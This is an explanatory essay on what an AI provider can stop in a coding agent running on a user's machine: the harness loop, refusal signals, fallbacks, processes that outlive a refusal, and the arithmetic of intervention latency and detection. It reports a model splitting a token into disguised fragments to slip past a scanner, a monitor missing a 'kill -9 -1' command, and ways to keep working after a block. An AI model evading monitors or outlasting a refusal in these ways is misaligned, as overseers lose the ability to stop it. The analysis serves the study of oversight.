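# Refusing the next model call: what an AI provider can stop in an agent running on a user's machine

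## How a local coding agent works and where the provider comes in

A command-line coding agent is a program that writes and repairs software on a person's computer, with a large language model choosing each step. The user starts it in a terminal (the text window for typing commands) and describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or gives up. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are widely used examples. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that more than 5 million people a week were using Codex in June 2026. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) gives a figure of 20 million for late August, which it attributes to the head of the product. Both figures cover every form of Codex, including one that runs in OpenAI's cloud, so they overstate local use.

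A local coding agent has two parts. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." The model runs on the servers of a company, the *provider*, which answers requests over the internet. The *harness* is an ordinary program on the user's machine that sends the requests and carries out the actions that the model's answers call for.

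Nearly everything of value to the user is on the harness's side: the files, the shell (the program that executes typed commands), and the stored passwords and access keys. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. This includes commands that use logins the user saved long ago to publish code, change a live website or delete cloud storage.

Claude Code mostly sends prompts and receives model outputs over the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains, though it also sends usage statistics and error logs unless the user turns them off. Anthropic also sells a version that runs in virtual machines it manages. It could shut down those machines, but it has no such control over a user's laptop.

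### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, follows a task through Codex CLI step by step. The harness first assembles a request with three main parts: general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, and the conversation so far. Codex starts the conversation with a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections its shell commands may access), a note of the current folder and shell type, and then the user's message.

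The harness sends this to the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for such requests. The model generates its output on OpenAI's servers, which stream it back in pieces. One request and its response make up a *model call*, and the model's output in that call is a *completion*.

A completion can be a plain message to the user, which ends the loop, or it can contain a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to do something. In Bolin's example, the tool call has an identification number, names the shell tool and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, adds the tool call and the printed text to the conversation under the same number, and sends a new request. The model then produces the next completion with the file's contents in its input.

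Stripped of everything else, the program looks like this:

```
conversation = instructions + tool list + user's message
repeat:
    completion = send(conversation)      # on the provider's servers
    add completion to conversation
    if completion has no tool calls: stop
    for each tool call in completion:
        output = run(tool call)          # on the user's machine
        add output to conversation
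```

Only the line with `send` involves the provider. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues analyzed follow this pattern. The smallest, a research program named Mini-SWE-Agent, has little beyond the loop itself, which fits in about twenty lines. The big commercial harnesses add permission rules, crash recovery and sub-agents (helpers that run loops of their own), but the basic loop is the same.

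The harness decides when to stop the loop, and different harnesses use different tests. In the scheme described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, each completion includes the reason the model stopped generating. The harness continues the loop only if that reason is `tool_use`; several other reasons, including `refusal`, end it. GitHub's Copilot CLI has an "autopilot" mode that is harder to stop. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, if the loop ends before the model has marked the task complete, the harness inserts a message urging the model to continue and restarts the loop.

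According to Bolin, as of January 2026 Codex resent the entire conversation with every request, because OpenAI wanted each request to stand alone, with no stored history on the server. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over *n* calls grows with *n*². Resending the conversation also meant that the provider received the harness's full record of the session at every call.

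*Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes a newer kind of connection that stays open for the whole session. The harness sends only what is new, and the server keeps the rest in memory. Most of Codex's traffic soon moved to this kind of connection. Some of OpenAI's safety classifiers, the separate models that flag rule-breaking requests or completions, now process only the new input instead of the whole history.

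Keeping a connection open doesn't change the order of events or give the provider a standing presence on the user's machine. In OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, the client still starts each model call by sending a `response.create` event with the latest tool outputs attached. Yu and Nathan's team built a prototype that treated a whole session as one long response. The server paused mid-generation, sent the tool call to the user's machine and waited for the result. A session would no longer have been divided into separate model calls, but the provider could still have refused to resume generation after a pause. The team dropped the design because it would have forced developers to learn an unfamiliar interface.

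### A session in four model calls

In an example Anthropic gives developers, the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the session takes four model calls. Tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly, and `npm test` is the usual command for running them in a JavaScript project.

| Model call | What the provider receives | What it can withhold | What then happens on the user's machine |
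|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task, instructions and tool list | The tool call for `npm test`, and with it the whole session | The harness runs the tests; three fail |
| 2 | The output of the failed tests | The tool calls to read two files | The harness reads `auth.ts` and its test file |
| 3 | The contents of both files | The edit and the second test run | The harness changes `auth.ts`, then runs the tests again; all pass |
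| 4 | The results of the edit and the tests | The closing message | Nothing further; the user reads the reply |

*Refusal at the next call* means that the provider declines to supply the completion in one of these rows for any reason, such as a classifier flagging the request or the account being suspended. The effect depends heavily on which call is refused. Refusing the first call prevents everything. Refusing the third leaves the project unchanged, apart from anything the first test run did. By the fourth, the harness has already edited the file and run the new code, so a refusal only removes the sentence telling the user so.

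The provider sees the result of an action only when the harness sends its next request. If a completion contains several tool calls, the harness normally works through all of them before sending that request. In the third row, the edit and the test run came from a single completion, so the harness needed nothing from Anthropic between them.

The provider also learns only what the harness reports. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, but the provider sees only those two words and then the text the script printed. If the script also emptied a database and printed nothing about it, the conversation contains no record of that. Long output may not arrive in full either, since Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, according to Anthropic.

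The model writes the tool calls themselves on the provider's servers, so the provider has the text of each call, such as `npm test` or a command to delete a folder, slightly before the user's machine does.

Unlike the provider, the user can cancel a tool call while it is running. In Claude Code, pressing Esc does this immediately, without a model call.

### Tools that the provider runs

The tools described so far run on the user's machine, but others run on the provider's servers. The tool list that Bolin prints for Codex includes both a shell tool, which starts processes on the local computer, and a web search tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The two look much alike in the model's input.

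Anthropic also divides tools by where they run. According to its *Tool reference*, Anthropic's servers run web searches, fetch pages, and execute code in an isolated container, while the developer's program runs shell commands, edits files, and controls the mouse and keyboard. In both cases, the model only writes the request.

Server-run tools have their own loop inside a single model call. The model requests a search, Anthropic's servers run it and feed back the results, and the model can then request another. The harness takes no part until the response arrives. Because the provider runs this code, it can stop the loop between searches or cut off a search in progress, without waiting for the next model call. Anthropic already interrupts the loop when it reaches a cap on iterations. The server then returns an unfinished response, which the client must send back to continue the work.

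When one completion calls both a server tool and a local tool, the local tool runs first. In an example from Anthropic's *Server tools*, the model asks the server to fetch a web page and the user's machine to run a command that prints the name of the operating system. The server returns the response at once, the user's machine runs the command, and the server fetches the page only when the next request includes the command's output. A provider that refused that next request would prevent the page fetch but not the command, which would already have run.

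For a coding agent, this direct control covers the less dangerous part of the work. Searching the web and reading pages rarely destroy anything, while the edits and shell commands that can do so run on the client. The exception is Anthropic's MCP connector, which lets Anthropic's servers call outside services' tools, some of which may well send messages or change records. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting such tools to a model.) But a harness can also connect to MCP tools itself, as Codex does with the ones its user configures, and the call then goes from the harness to the tool without passing through the provider's servers.

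Before Claude Code's own page-fetching tool, WebFetch, retrieves a page, the harness sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. This request isn't a model call, but Anthropic's answer can still block an action on the user's machine. The check applies only to WebFetch, and the user can disable it in the settings.

### What counts as a turn

Sources define "turn" differently, which makes it hard to count how much an agent does between one human message and the next. Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. GitHub defines it as "a single LLM API call and its consequences". Anthropic and OpenAI are each inconsistent too. Anthropic's guide for developers counts the test-fixing session as four turns, but in its reference for Claude Code's tools a turn lasts from the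 user's message until the model finishes responding. OpenAI's instructions for the persistent connection use the word for one model call, which differs from Bolin's definition.

Anthropic lets developers cap a session with the `max_turns` setting, and a value of 2 would have stopped the example above before the edit. If the setting counted turns in Bolin's sense, the same value would have let the agent finish that job and a second one. From here on, "turn" has Bolin's meaning, everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, and "model call" refers to the smaller unit.

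### The claim to be tested

The loop's design suggests a simple view of the provider's power over a running agent. This view has two parts, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

The provider can act only when the harness calls it. While the harness is running a command, the provider is waiting for a request and has no way to stop the process on the user's machine. This would be false if the provider had some channel for interrupting local work without first receiving a request from the harness.

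The second part is that refusing the next call is the provider's only way to intervene in real time, meaning fast enough to change what the agent does in the current session. Retraining the model or suing the user is too slow to count. This part is harder to defend than it was, because some providers now review a tool call after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. If such a check can stop a single command and let the session continue, it is hard to describe as just another refusal of the next call.

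## What happens on the user's machine when the provider refuses

When a provider refuses a model call, nothing on the user's computer shuts down. The harness receives either an error or a reply with no usable tool call, and its code determines what happens next. It may end the turn, wait and try again, or send the same request to a different model. The user also has options that the harness won't take by itself, so the effect of a refusal depends about as much on the harness and the user as on the provider.

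### The forms a refusal takes

The most deliberate form comes from a safety classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes it as a normal response, not an error. The server returns HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, with a body that looks like this once cut down to the fields that matter:

```
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "category": "cyber" }
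}
```

The empty `content` means that the classifier blocked the request before the model had produced anything. If a classifier stops the model midway, `content` holds the partial output, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Because the status is 200, a company that monitors its agents by counting server errors won't notice refusals.

Anthropic names five categories of refusal: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (helping to build competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (asking the model to write out its internal reasoning) and `general_harms` (the rest of the usage policy). These categories cover misuse, so an agent that deletes its user's files by mistake fits none of the first four, and its mistake is hard to describe as a breach of the usage policy. `cyber` probably matters most for coding agents, and legitimate security work can also trigger it. When a request is refused before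 any output, Anthropic bills for it only if the refusal falls in a category where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, `cyber` was not one of those categories.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists two other kinds of refusal. If a request fails a validation check, the server returns a 400 error. The model may also decline in ordinary prose. The harness can't reliably distinguish a prose refusal from a finished job, because both are messages without a tool call and both end the loop.

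OpenAI and Google have similar signals under other names. In OpenAI's Responses API, a message can include a part of type `refusal` that contains the model's refusal text. If a filter cuts a response short, the response has the status `incomplete` and the reason `content_filter`. Google's Gemini API returns a `blockReason` when it rejects the prompt and a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY` when it stops the output.

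When a provider blocks an account, the agent receives an error. Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code lists one for a disabled organization. Users usually get this error because an old API key (a secret string that identifies the paying account) is still in their settings. Another error tells the user that the account is on hold, which means Anthropic has suspended it. It appears when Claude Code tries to renew the saved login or when the user signs in again through the browser. A plain 401 error covers recently revoked credentials and deactivated accounts. None of these errors depends on the content of the conversation, so an account block affects every session that uses the account.

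A refusal can also come from the user's company. Administrators at a company with Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have each request checked against company policy, and if the check denies a request, Claude Code doesn't resend it to any model. The API also rejects requests from versions of Claude Code that are too old for the selected model. This gives Anthropic modest control over software on the user's machine, because it can require the user to update Claude Code before using that model.

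Rate limits and outages have the same immediate effect as a deliberate refusal, but Claude Code treats many of these failures as temporary and retries up to ten times, with growing pauses. When a subscription allowance runs out, it instead blocks further requests until a stated reset time. In an interactive session, it can wait for that time and then continue the interrupted task, so an agent that stopped in the evening may resume before its user returns.

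### Why the work often continues

After a classifier refusal, Anthropic recommends sending the same request to another Claude model. If a developer sets the `fallbacks` field to `"default"`, the server retries within the same API call, using the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. Developers can also name up to three fallback models themselves. The harness receives a single response. If a fallback model wrote a tool call, the harness runs it, and the session continues with little more than a delay.

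After the switch, later requests in that conversation that also include `fallbacks` go straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids a first attempt that would probably fail again. To recognize the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of its earlier part along with the model's name. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort, so a request may sometimes go to the first model again.

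Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a request that is too risky for a strong model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Switching to a weaker model after a refusal gives someone trying to write malware less capable help. But it offers little protection against an agent that is about to cause damage by accident, since a weaker model can also write a delete command.

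Some refusal categories, including `reasoning_extraction`, have no recommended second model to fall back on, so the refusal stands. It also stands if the second model is overloaded. A rate limit or outage on the first model doesn't trigger the fallback. Claude Code has its own version of the fallback and switches models automatically in some cases.

If no other model takes over, sending a new message usually triggers the same refusal. Anthropic explains that its usage-policy check covers the full conversation, not only the latest message. Closing Claude Code and reopening the session doesn't help, because the saved transcript still contains the offending text. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, before continuing. In Claude Code, the user can press Esc twice or type `/rewind` to go back to an earlier point, or type `/clear`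 to start a new conversation in the same project.

A classifier refusal stops only one conversation. The project folder stays as the agent left it, including any half-finished edits, and the user can start a new conversation on it within seconds. A user with bad intentions can do the same, though the classifier checks each rephrased request again.

Account suspension is harder to get around, because every conversation on the account fails. But Anthropic points out that a user with another account or API key that the suspension doesn't affect can keep working while the matter is resolved. They can continue the same session because the harness keeps its own copy. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of version 2.1.88, reports that Claude Code writes each session to a mostly append-only file on the user's disk and can later rebuild the conversation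 from it. It doesn't restore the permissions granted for that session, so the user has to approve those actions again. Some web-search results may also be lost, because the API rejects encrypted content that it can't decrypt, such as results produced for a different organization. Claude Code then retries once without them.

The user can also keep the harness and change the provider. Codex also stores its history on the user's disk, and Bolin explains that users can configure its model endpoint (the address where it sends requests). It can use any server that implements the Responses API, including one on the user's own computer. Claude Code is built around Anthropic's format, but the blogger georgesung, in *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, changed some environment variables to send its model calls through Ollama, a program for running and accessing open models. Claude Code then ran its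 usual loop of tool calls with GLM 4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two simple tests.

Many harnesses make it easier than Claude Code does to keep working after a provider refuses. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Aider, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent share a library that connects to more than 100 models, and a harness called Pi has built-in support for 35 providers. OpenClaw, a general assistant, rotates between login profiles, records which one last worked and temporarily stops using those that fail. Its developers presumably wanted reliability, but the same code might switch away from a suspended key without human involvement. Codex can import Claude Code's sessions and settings, so someone whom Anthropic has blocked could continue the work with OpenAI.

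Most of these routes require a person to notice the refusal and choose to go on. If the agent is doing something its user never wanted, the user has no reason to restart it, so it stays stopped. If the user wants the work done, a refusal may only delay it and perhaps mean using a weaker model. Fallbacks that a developer set up in advance are more of a problem, because they keep the agent running before anyone has looked at what it was doing.

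### What can run before the response is complete

The simplified loop in the previous section waits for the whole completion and only then runs the tool calls. Some harnesses don't wait.

Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* explains that a tool call in a streamed completion begins with an event containing an empty input, followed by fragments of the real input and a closing event. The harness joins the fragments and can then read the finished call, even if the model is still writing the next one. Anthropic says that Claude Code passes each piece of a response to the surrounding program as soon as it is complete. A response with a sentence of text and a tool call therefore produces two separate messages.

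In the version of Claude Code that Liu and colleagues studied, the main execution path also starts tools while the response is still streaming in, and a fallback path works through the calls in batches. Read-only operations can run in parallel, while shell commands and other changes run one at a time. Each tool call must still pass the permission system before it runs.

In the third model call of the test-fixing example, one completion contained both an edit to `auth.ts` and a second test run. With early execution, the harness could be saving the edit while the model is still writing `npm test`. If a classifier stopped the response at that moment, it would prevent the test run but not the edit.

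Not all agents start running tool calls before the model's response ends. In the Mini-SWE-Agent loop that Barbaste and colleagues print, the program receives the whole response before executing what is in it. OpenHands likewise runs a response's tool calls as a batch. Codex puts calls from the streamed response into an ordered queue that can run them in parallel, but it is unclear from this description whether the first call starts before the response ends. While the model is still generating, PASTE, a research system that Liu and colleagues mention, runs tool calls it predicts the model will make.

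According to Anthropic, if a technical failure (a server error or dropped connection) interrupts a streamed response after the model has completed a tool call, Claude Code keeps the completed parts, runs the finished tool calls, and continues the turn from their results. It doesn't resend the request, because that could run the same call twice. After a server error, versions older than 2.1.199 discarded whatever had arrived and treated the turn as failed.

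Cutting the connection would not stop a tool call that the provider had already delivered in full. To stop the agent, the provider would have to wait for the harness to send the call's results, then refuse that request.

A mid-stream refusal differs from a broken stream because the stream closes in an orderly way, with `refusal` as the reason. Claude Code's treatment of broken streams therefore doesn't show how it handles refusals. Anthropic advises developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it, which suggests the opposite of how Claude Code treats broken streams. It remains an open question whether Claude Code discards or runs a tool call that the model finished before the refusal. If the harness had already started the call and changed a file, removing the call from the conversation wouldn't undo the change.

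When fallback happens mid-stream, the second model continues from the partial output but receives only its text. Anthropic tells developers to drop any client-side tool calls made before the handover when they send the conversation back. This is safe if those calls never ran, but if the harness had already run one, the new model would have no record of it and might repeat it. Repeating a call that rewrites a file is usually harmless, but repeating one that adds a payment to a database would record the payment twice.

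A refusal can also leave a tool call unfinished. Anthropic tells developers to treat the input of such a call as incomplete. The harness usually can't run it anyway, because the cut-off text isn't valid data, but a program that tries to repair the text can make it dangerous. If the model was writing `rm -rf build/cache` and a repair turned the fragment into `rm -rf build`, the command would be valid but would delete far more than intended. By default, Anthropic's servers hold back each parameter until it is complete, which should prevent this, but developers can turn that off for speed. When a response hits the length limit, Pi fails every tool call in it without running any, because repaired inputs can look valid while missing their end.

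### What keeps running

In the simple case, the harness requests the next completion only after a command has finished, so no command is running when the provider refuses. If the provider suspends an account while a command is running, the command continues until it finishes or reaches its time limit, and the provider refuses the session's next model call.

The harness sets the time limit on shell commands, so the limit still applies when the provider is refusing every request. Claude Code's documented default is two minutes. The model can specify up to ten, and the user can change both the default and the maximum. A command that reaches the limit isn't always killed, because Claude Code can move it to the background. Most commands finish well before the limit. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that Claude's median shell command took less than a second, though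 tool calls of over a minute made up 92% of total tool time.

Background processes keep running without further model calls. An agent may start a web server for testing, or a script that works through a large set of files, and then move on to another task. If the provider then refuses a model call, the interactive harness returns to its prompt and the script continues. The harness can kill processes it has started. Liu and colleagues describe a mechanism that ends other running subprocesses when a shell command fails, but a refused model call is not a failed command and so would not trigger it. Closing the harness may not stop these processes either, since standard Unix tools such as `nohup` let a process outlive the program that launched it.

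Scheduled jobs can last much longer. If the agent schedules a cleanup script to run every night on the user's computer, the script will keep running whatever happens to the account. The provider can interfere only if the job itself calls the model. For example, Anthropic would refuse the first request from a nightly `claude -p` command, which runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run in its own cloud, and it could stop those directly.

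The provider has even less control over changes on other companies' servers. An email stays sent, and a rented cloud machine keeps costing money. Pushing code to a shared repository may start an automatic process that tests the code and publishes it to a live website. These steps no longer involve the harness or the model's provider.

Each subagent makes its own model calls, so when a provider suspends the account, each one stops at its next call. A subagent in the middle of a long test run therefore stops later than the rest. But a classifier refusal in a Claude Code subagent needn't affect the main conversation, because the subagent has a separate context. If a subagent's request fails permanently, for instance because of a usage limit, Claude Code ends the subagent and gives the main agent an error. After a rate limit or server failure, it may pass on the text the subagent had already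 produced, marked as incomplete.

The agent also needs a completion to clean up after itself. Suppose it has stopped a database to move some files and plans to restart it in the next step. If the provider refuses the call between those steps, the database stays down until a person notices. The provider can't easily pick a better moment, because the conversation may not show that anything is in a fragile state.

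Claude Code's Remote Control feature complicates the claim that the provider must wait for a model call. It lets a user follow a local session from another device and answer its questions. The messages pass through a server that Anthropic runs, and Anthropic's error reference mentions a Stop among them. So while Remote Control is connected, a stop order can reach the user's machine separately from the model calls. The feature is meant for the user, who has to turn it on, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a tool for its own interventions. Suspending the account would also tend to close this channel, because when Anthropic stops accepting the saved login, Claude Code disconnects Remote Control and leaves the local session running.

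### Undoing what the agent has done

Refusing a call changes nothing that earlier calls brought about. For that the user needs a copy of the earlier state.

Claude Code makes some of these copies itself. As it edits files, it saves local snapshots of them, called checkpoints. With `/rewind`, the user can return to a checkpoint and restore the files, the conversation or both. The user can still do this after a refusal, and Anthropic recommends rewinding the conversation as a way out of one. The provider can't rewind the files itself, because the snapshots are on the user's disk. Rewinding is also unavailable in the non-interactive mode started with `-p`, which people use for scripts and unattended jobs, where nobody is likely to catch a mistake early.

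The snapshots protect the user well against a bad edit, but they cover only edits made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a folder with a shell command or runs a program that rewrites fifty files, there may be nothing to restore. The snapshots also leave out databases and everything on remote services, so they offer little protection against the accidents people fear most.

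Other harnesses rely on Git, the standard system for recording versions of code. According to Liu and colleagues, Aider uses Git rollback as its main safety mechanism. Git can restore a file deleted by a shell command if someone had committed it (saved it into Git's history). It can't recover files it is set to ignore, which often include local databases and settings files containing passwords.

Rewinding only the conversation erases the model's record of the removed steps but leaves their side effects in place. If one of those steps was a shell command that installed a package or changed a database, the model will plan its next step as if the command had never run. A user who rewinds to escape a refusal may need to tell the model what has already been done.

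### How the forms compare

The table gives the usual result for Claude Code. "Current command" means a shell command that the agent is running, or has just run, when the provider refuses or fails.

| Form of refusal | Current command | Background processes | Subagents | Next step | Past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier refusal before any output | Already finished | Continue | Others can continue in their own conversations | A fallback model may supply it; otherwise the user must rewind or start afresh | Remain |
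| Classifier refusal midway through a response | A tool call from the same response may already have started | Continue | Others can continue in their own conversations | A fallback model may continue from the partial text | Remain, including any from this response |
| Account suspended or organization disabled | Runs until it ends or reaches its limit | Continue | Each stops at its own next model call | None until the user switches account or provider, or the provider restores access | Remain |
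| Usage limit reached | Runs until it ends or reaches its limit | Continue | Each stops at its next call that the limit covers | Blocked until the reset, then may resume automatically | Remain |
| Overload or outage before any output | Already finished | Continue | An affected subagent stops if its retries run out | Claude Code retries up to ten times | Remain |
| Connection lost midway through a response | Claude Code runs the tool calls that the model finished | Continue | Claude Code may prompt a cut-off subagent to continue | The turn continues from the results of any finished calls | Remain, including any from this response |

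## How much can happen before a refusal takes effect: the arithmetic

*Intervention latency* is the time from the first sign of harm to the moment the agent can take no further steps. In that time, the provider has to detect the harm, decide to refuse, and wait for the harness to make its next model call. The provider has a good deal of control over detection, almost complete control over the decision, and very little control over the wait.

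### Detection, decision and the wait

Detection can start while the model is still generating text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors, run on OpenAI's own research jobs, that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text). But a command's results reach the provider only with the next request. If a ten-minute command deletes the wrong files in its first second, and nothing in its text looked dangerous, the provider can't detect the deletion for at least ten minutes, however good its classifier is.

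A classifier that refuses automatically decides almost instantly, but people take longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the stop can take longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 incident, the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

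The order to stop also has to reach the servers that run the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the servers check a job's permission when it next requests model output, and refuse if Control Room has marked it as stopped. So OpenAI uses refusal at the next call even on its own infrastructure. The 35 seconds come from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room itself breaks down, the servers refuse by default. OpenAI's customer services have a different architecture and their own emergency measures, so a suspended Codex account may stop faster or slower.

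The wait before a refusal takes effect depends on how long the current command runs. That depends on the command the model issued, the speed of the user's computer and the harness's time limit, which the user can change.

### How long the wait lasts

Suppose the provider decides to refuse the next model call at a random moment while the agent's commands are running. The average wait before the refusal takes effect is half the average command length if all commands are equally long. It is longer if their lengths vary, because a random moment is more likely to fall inside a long command than a short one.

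Let *X* be the length of a command and E[ ] the average over all commands. The chance of landing in a command is proportional to its length. Inside a command of length *x*, every moment is equally likely, so the average time remaining is *x*/2. Weighting each *x*/2 by *x* gives a standard result of renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with repeated events:

```
mean wait = E[X²] / (2 × E[X])
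```

In an invented example, an agent runs nine commands of 2 seconds each and one of 600 seconds, the longest limit the model can request in Claude Code by default. The mean command lasts 61.8 seconds. The mean of the squared lengths is 36,003.6, and dividing that by twice 61.8 gives a mean wait of about 291 seconds. The long command takes up 97% of the running time, so the decision nearly always falls inside it, on average halfway through. If all ten commands had lasted 61.8 seconds, the mean wait would have been 31 seconds.

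The example is extreme, but the sessions recorded in *TraceLab* are similar in that most shell commands are very short and long calls take up nearly all the tool time.

The provider may also decide to refuse while the model is generating, and can then cut off the response without waiting for a command to finish. If each completion in the example takes 10 seconds, the mean wait over the whole session drops to 251 seconds. Limiting the long command to 120 seconds reduces the wait more, to a mean of 52 seconds, counting only the time when commands are running. But if Claude Code moves the command to the background at the limit, the command keeps running.

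The weakest assumption here is that the decision to refuse comes at a random moment. A fast classifier finishes during a model call or just after it. If it finishes before the completed tool call leaves the server, the command never runs. If it finishes slightly too late, the refusal takes effect only after almost the full length of the command, which averages 61.8 seconds if every command in the example is equally likely to trigger the classifier. The 291-second figure better fits slower decisions, such as those of a person reviewing earlier steps, because their timing is unrelated to the current command.

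Some agents don't pause while a command runs. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) studies agents that observe, reason and act at the same time, and warns that one may emit a harmful action before slower monitoring can intervene. Such an agent might call the model again while a long command is still running, which would give the provider an earlier chance to refuse. But several actions would be more likely to be in progress when it did.

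### Harm by one command and harm by many

The agent can choose new actions during detection and decision, but not during the wait. So for harm that builds up over several steps, counting tool calls is more useful than counting seconds.

Suppose a harm requires all of *N* tool calls, each in its own completion, and the provider detects each call with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the provider responds by refusing the next model call, detecting one tool call prevents the one after it, but detecting the last prevents nothing because that call has already run. The agent therefore completes the harm if the provider misses the first *N* − 1 calls. With a check before execution, detecting the last call also prevents the harm, so the provider has to miss all *N*. If detection and decision take long enough for the agent to make *d* extra calls before the refusal, the provider can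 prevent the harm only by detecting one of the first *N* − 1 − *d* calls.

```
check before execution:             (1 − p)^N
refusal at the next call:           (1 − p)^(N − 1)
refusal after d further calls:      (1 − p)^(N − 1 − d),  or 1 if N ≤ d + 1
```

The table shows the chance that the agent completes the harm when *p* is 0.3, a value chosen purely for illustration.

| Tool calls needed | Check before execution | Refusal at the next call | Refusal with a lag of 5 calls |
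|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 24% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 24% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.7% |

Refusing the next call can't stop a harm that takes only one command, even with a better classifier. If the harm takes ten calls, refusal is nearly as effective as a check before execution, provided that detection is prompt. The check gives the provider one more chance to detect each harm, so it stops 30% of those that would get past the refusal, however many calls they take. When harms take many calls, few get past the refusal, so the check stops few additional ones.

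Lag matters much more in long sequences. With a lag of five calls, the chance of completing a ten-call harm rises from 4% to 24%, and any harm of six calls or fewer is always completed. If an agent's commands take 2 seconds and its completions 10, it makes a call every 12 seconds, so five calls take only a minute. At that rate, a 35-second delay lets through about three more calls and a 30-minute delay about 150. An agent whose commands each take ten minutes would make only about three calls in the same half hour. It may take longer to stop, but it does fewer new things in the meantime.

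Some monitoring is designed to run after an interaction ends, too late to stop it. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site. Such a review can still lead staff to prevent a later interaction.

### Where the assumptions fail

The table's most generous assumption is that detection is independent from call to call. Suppose instead that half of all harmful sessions are of a kind the classifier has a 60% chance of detecting at each call, and the other half are of a kind it never detects. The average *p* is still 0.3, but the agent now completes a ten-call harm about 50% of the time with either method, because extra chances don't help in the sessions the classifier can't recognize.

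Agents can also cause correlated misses by adapting to the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked a model's attempt to use an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the whole trajectory (the sequence of actions so far) and can pause the session and alert the user.

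With a monitor of that sort, detection becomes more likely as evidence accumulates, so *p* starts low and rises. *Bistable by Construction* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, cites E. S. Page's 1954 statistical work on continuous inspection, in which an inspector keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Accumulating evidence this way suits long sequences but helps little with a single command that arrives without warning.

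The total number of calls may also be the wrong thing to count. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a monitor on recorded sessions, marking the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. They reward the monitor for stopping the agent at that last step and exclude all later steps from training. In the formulas above, *N* should therefore count the steps from the first visible sign of risk to the last point at which the harm can be prevented, inclusive.

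Suppose an agent spends nine calls collecting customer records and sends them to a stranger in the tenth. If the collecting looks suspicious, *N* is 10. If it looks like ordinary work, *N* is 1, and a refusal at the next call comes too late. *N* is also 1 if the agent deletes a database in its first call and spends the next nine trying to restore it. In that case, a refusal could make things worse by interrupting the repair.

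Other harm accumulates evenly. If an agent deletes one folder per call and would delete ten if nobody stopped it, then with independent detection and *p* at 0.3, the average number of folders lost is 2.3 with a check before execution, 3.2 with refusal at the next call, and 7.8 with a lag of five calls. Even with that lag, refusal saves about two folders on average.

A completion that contains several tool calls gives the provider fewer chances to refuse. If the agent makes its ten calls in two completions of five, and the provider detects problems only after delivering each completion, only detections in the first completion help. The chance of completing the harm then rises from 4% to 17%. If all ten calls are in one completion, the chance is 100%. Checking every call separately still keeps the chance to 2.8%.

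A script can reduce *N* further, since one command can loop through every folder on a disk. If the model wrote the script in an earlier call, the provider at least received its text and had one chance to act before the agent ran it. If the script was already in the project, the provider may see only its name. A user who means harm can take advantage of this by packing the work into as few calls as possible. The number of calls may also be small in an accident, even though nobody is trying to keep it down. In a replay of earlier failures, OpenAI's trajectory monitor missed a model running `kill -9 -1`, which would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out without taking effect, and OpenAI rated the miss as low-severity.

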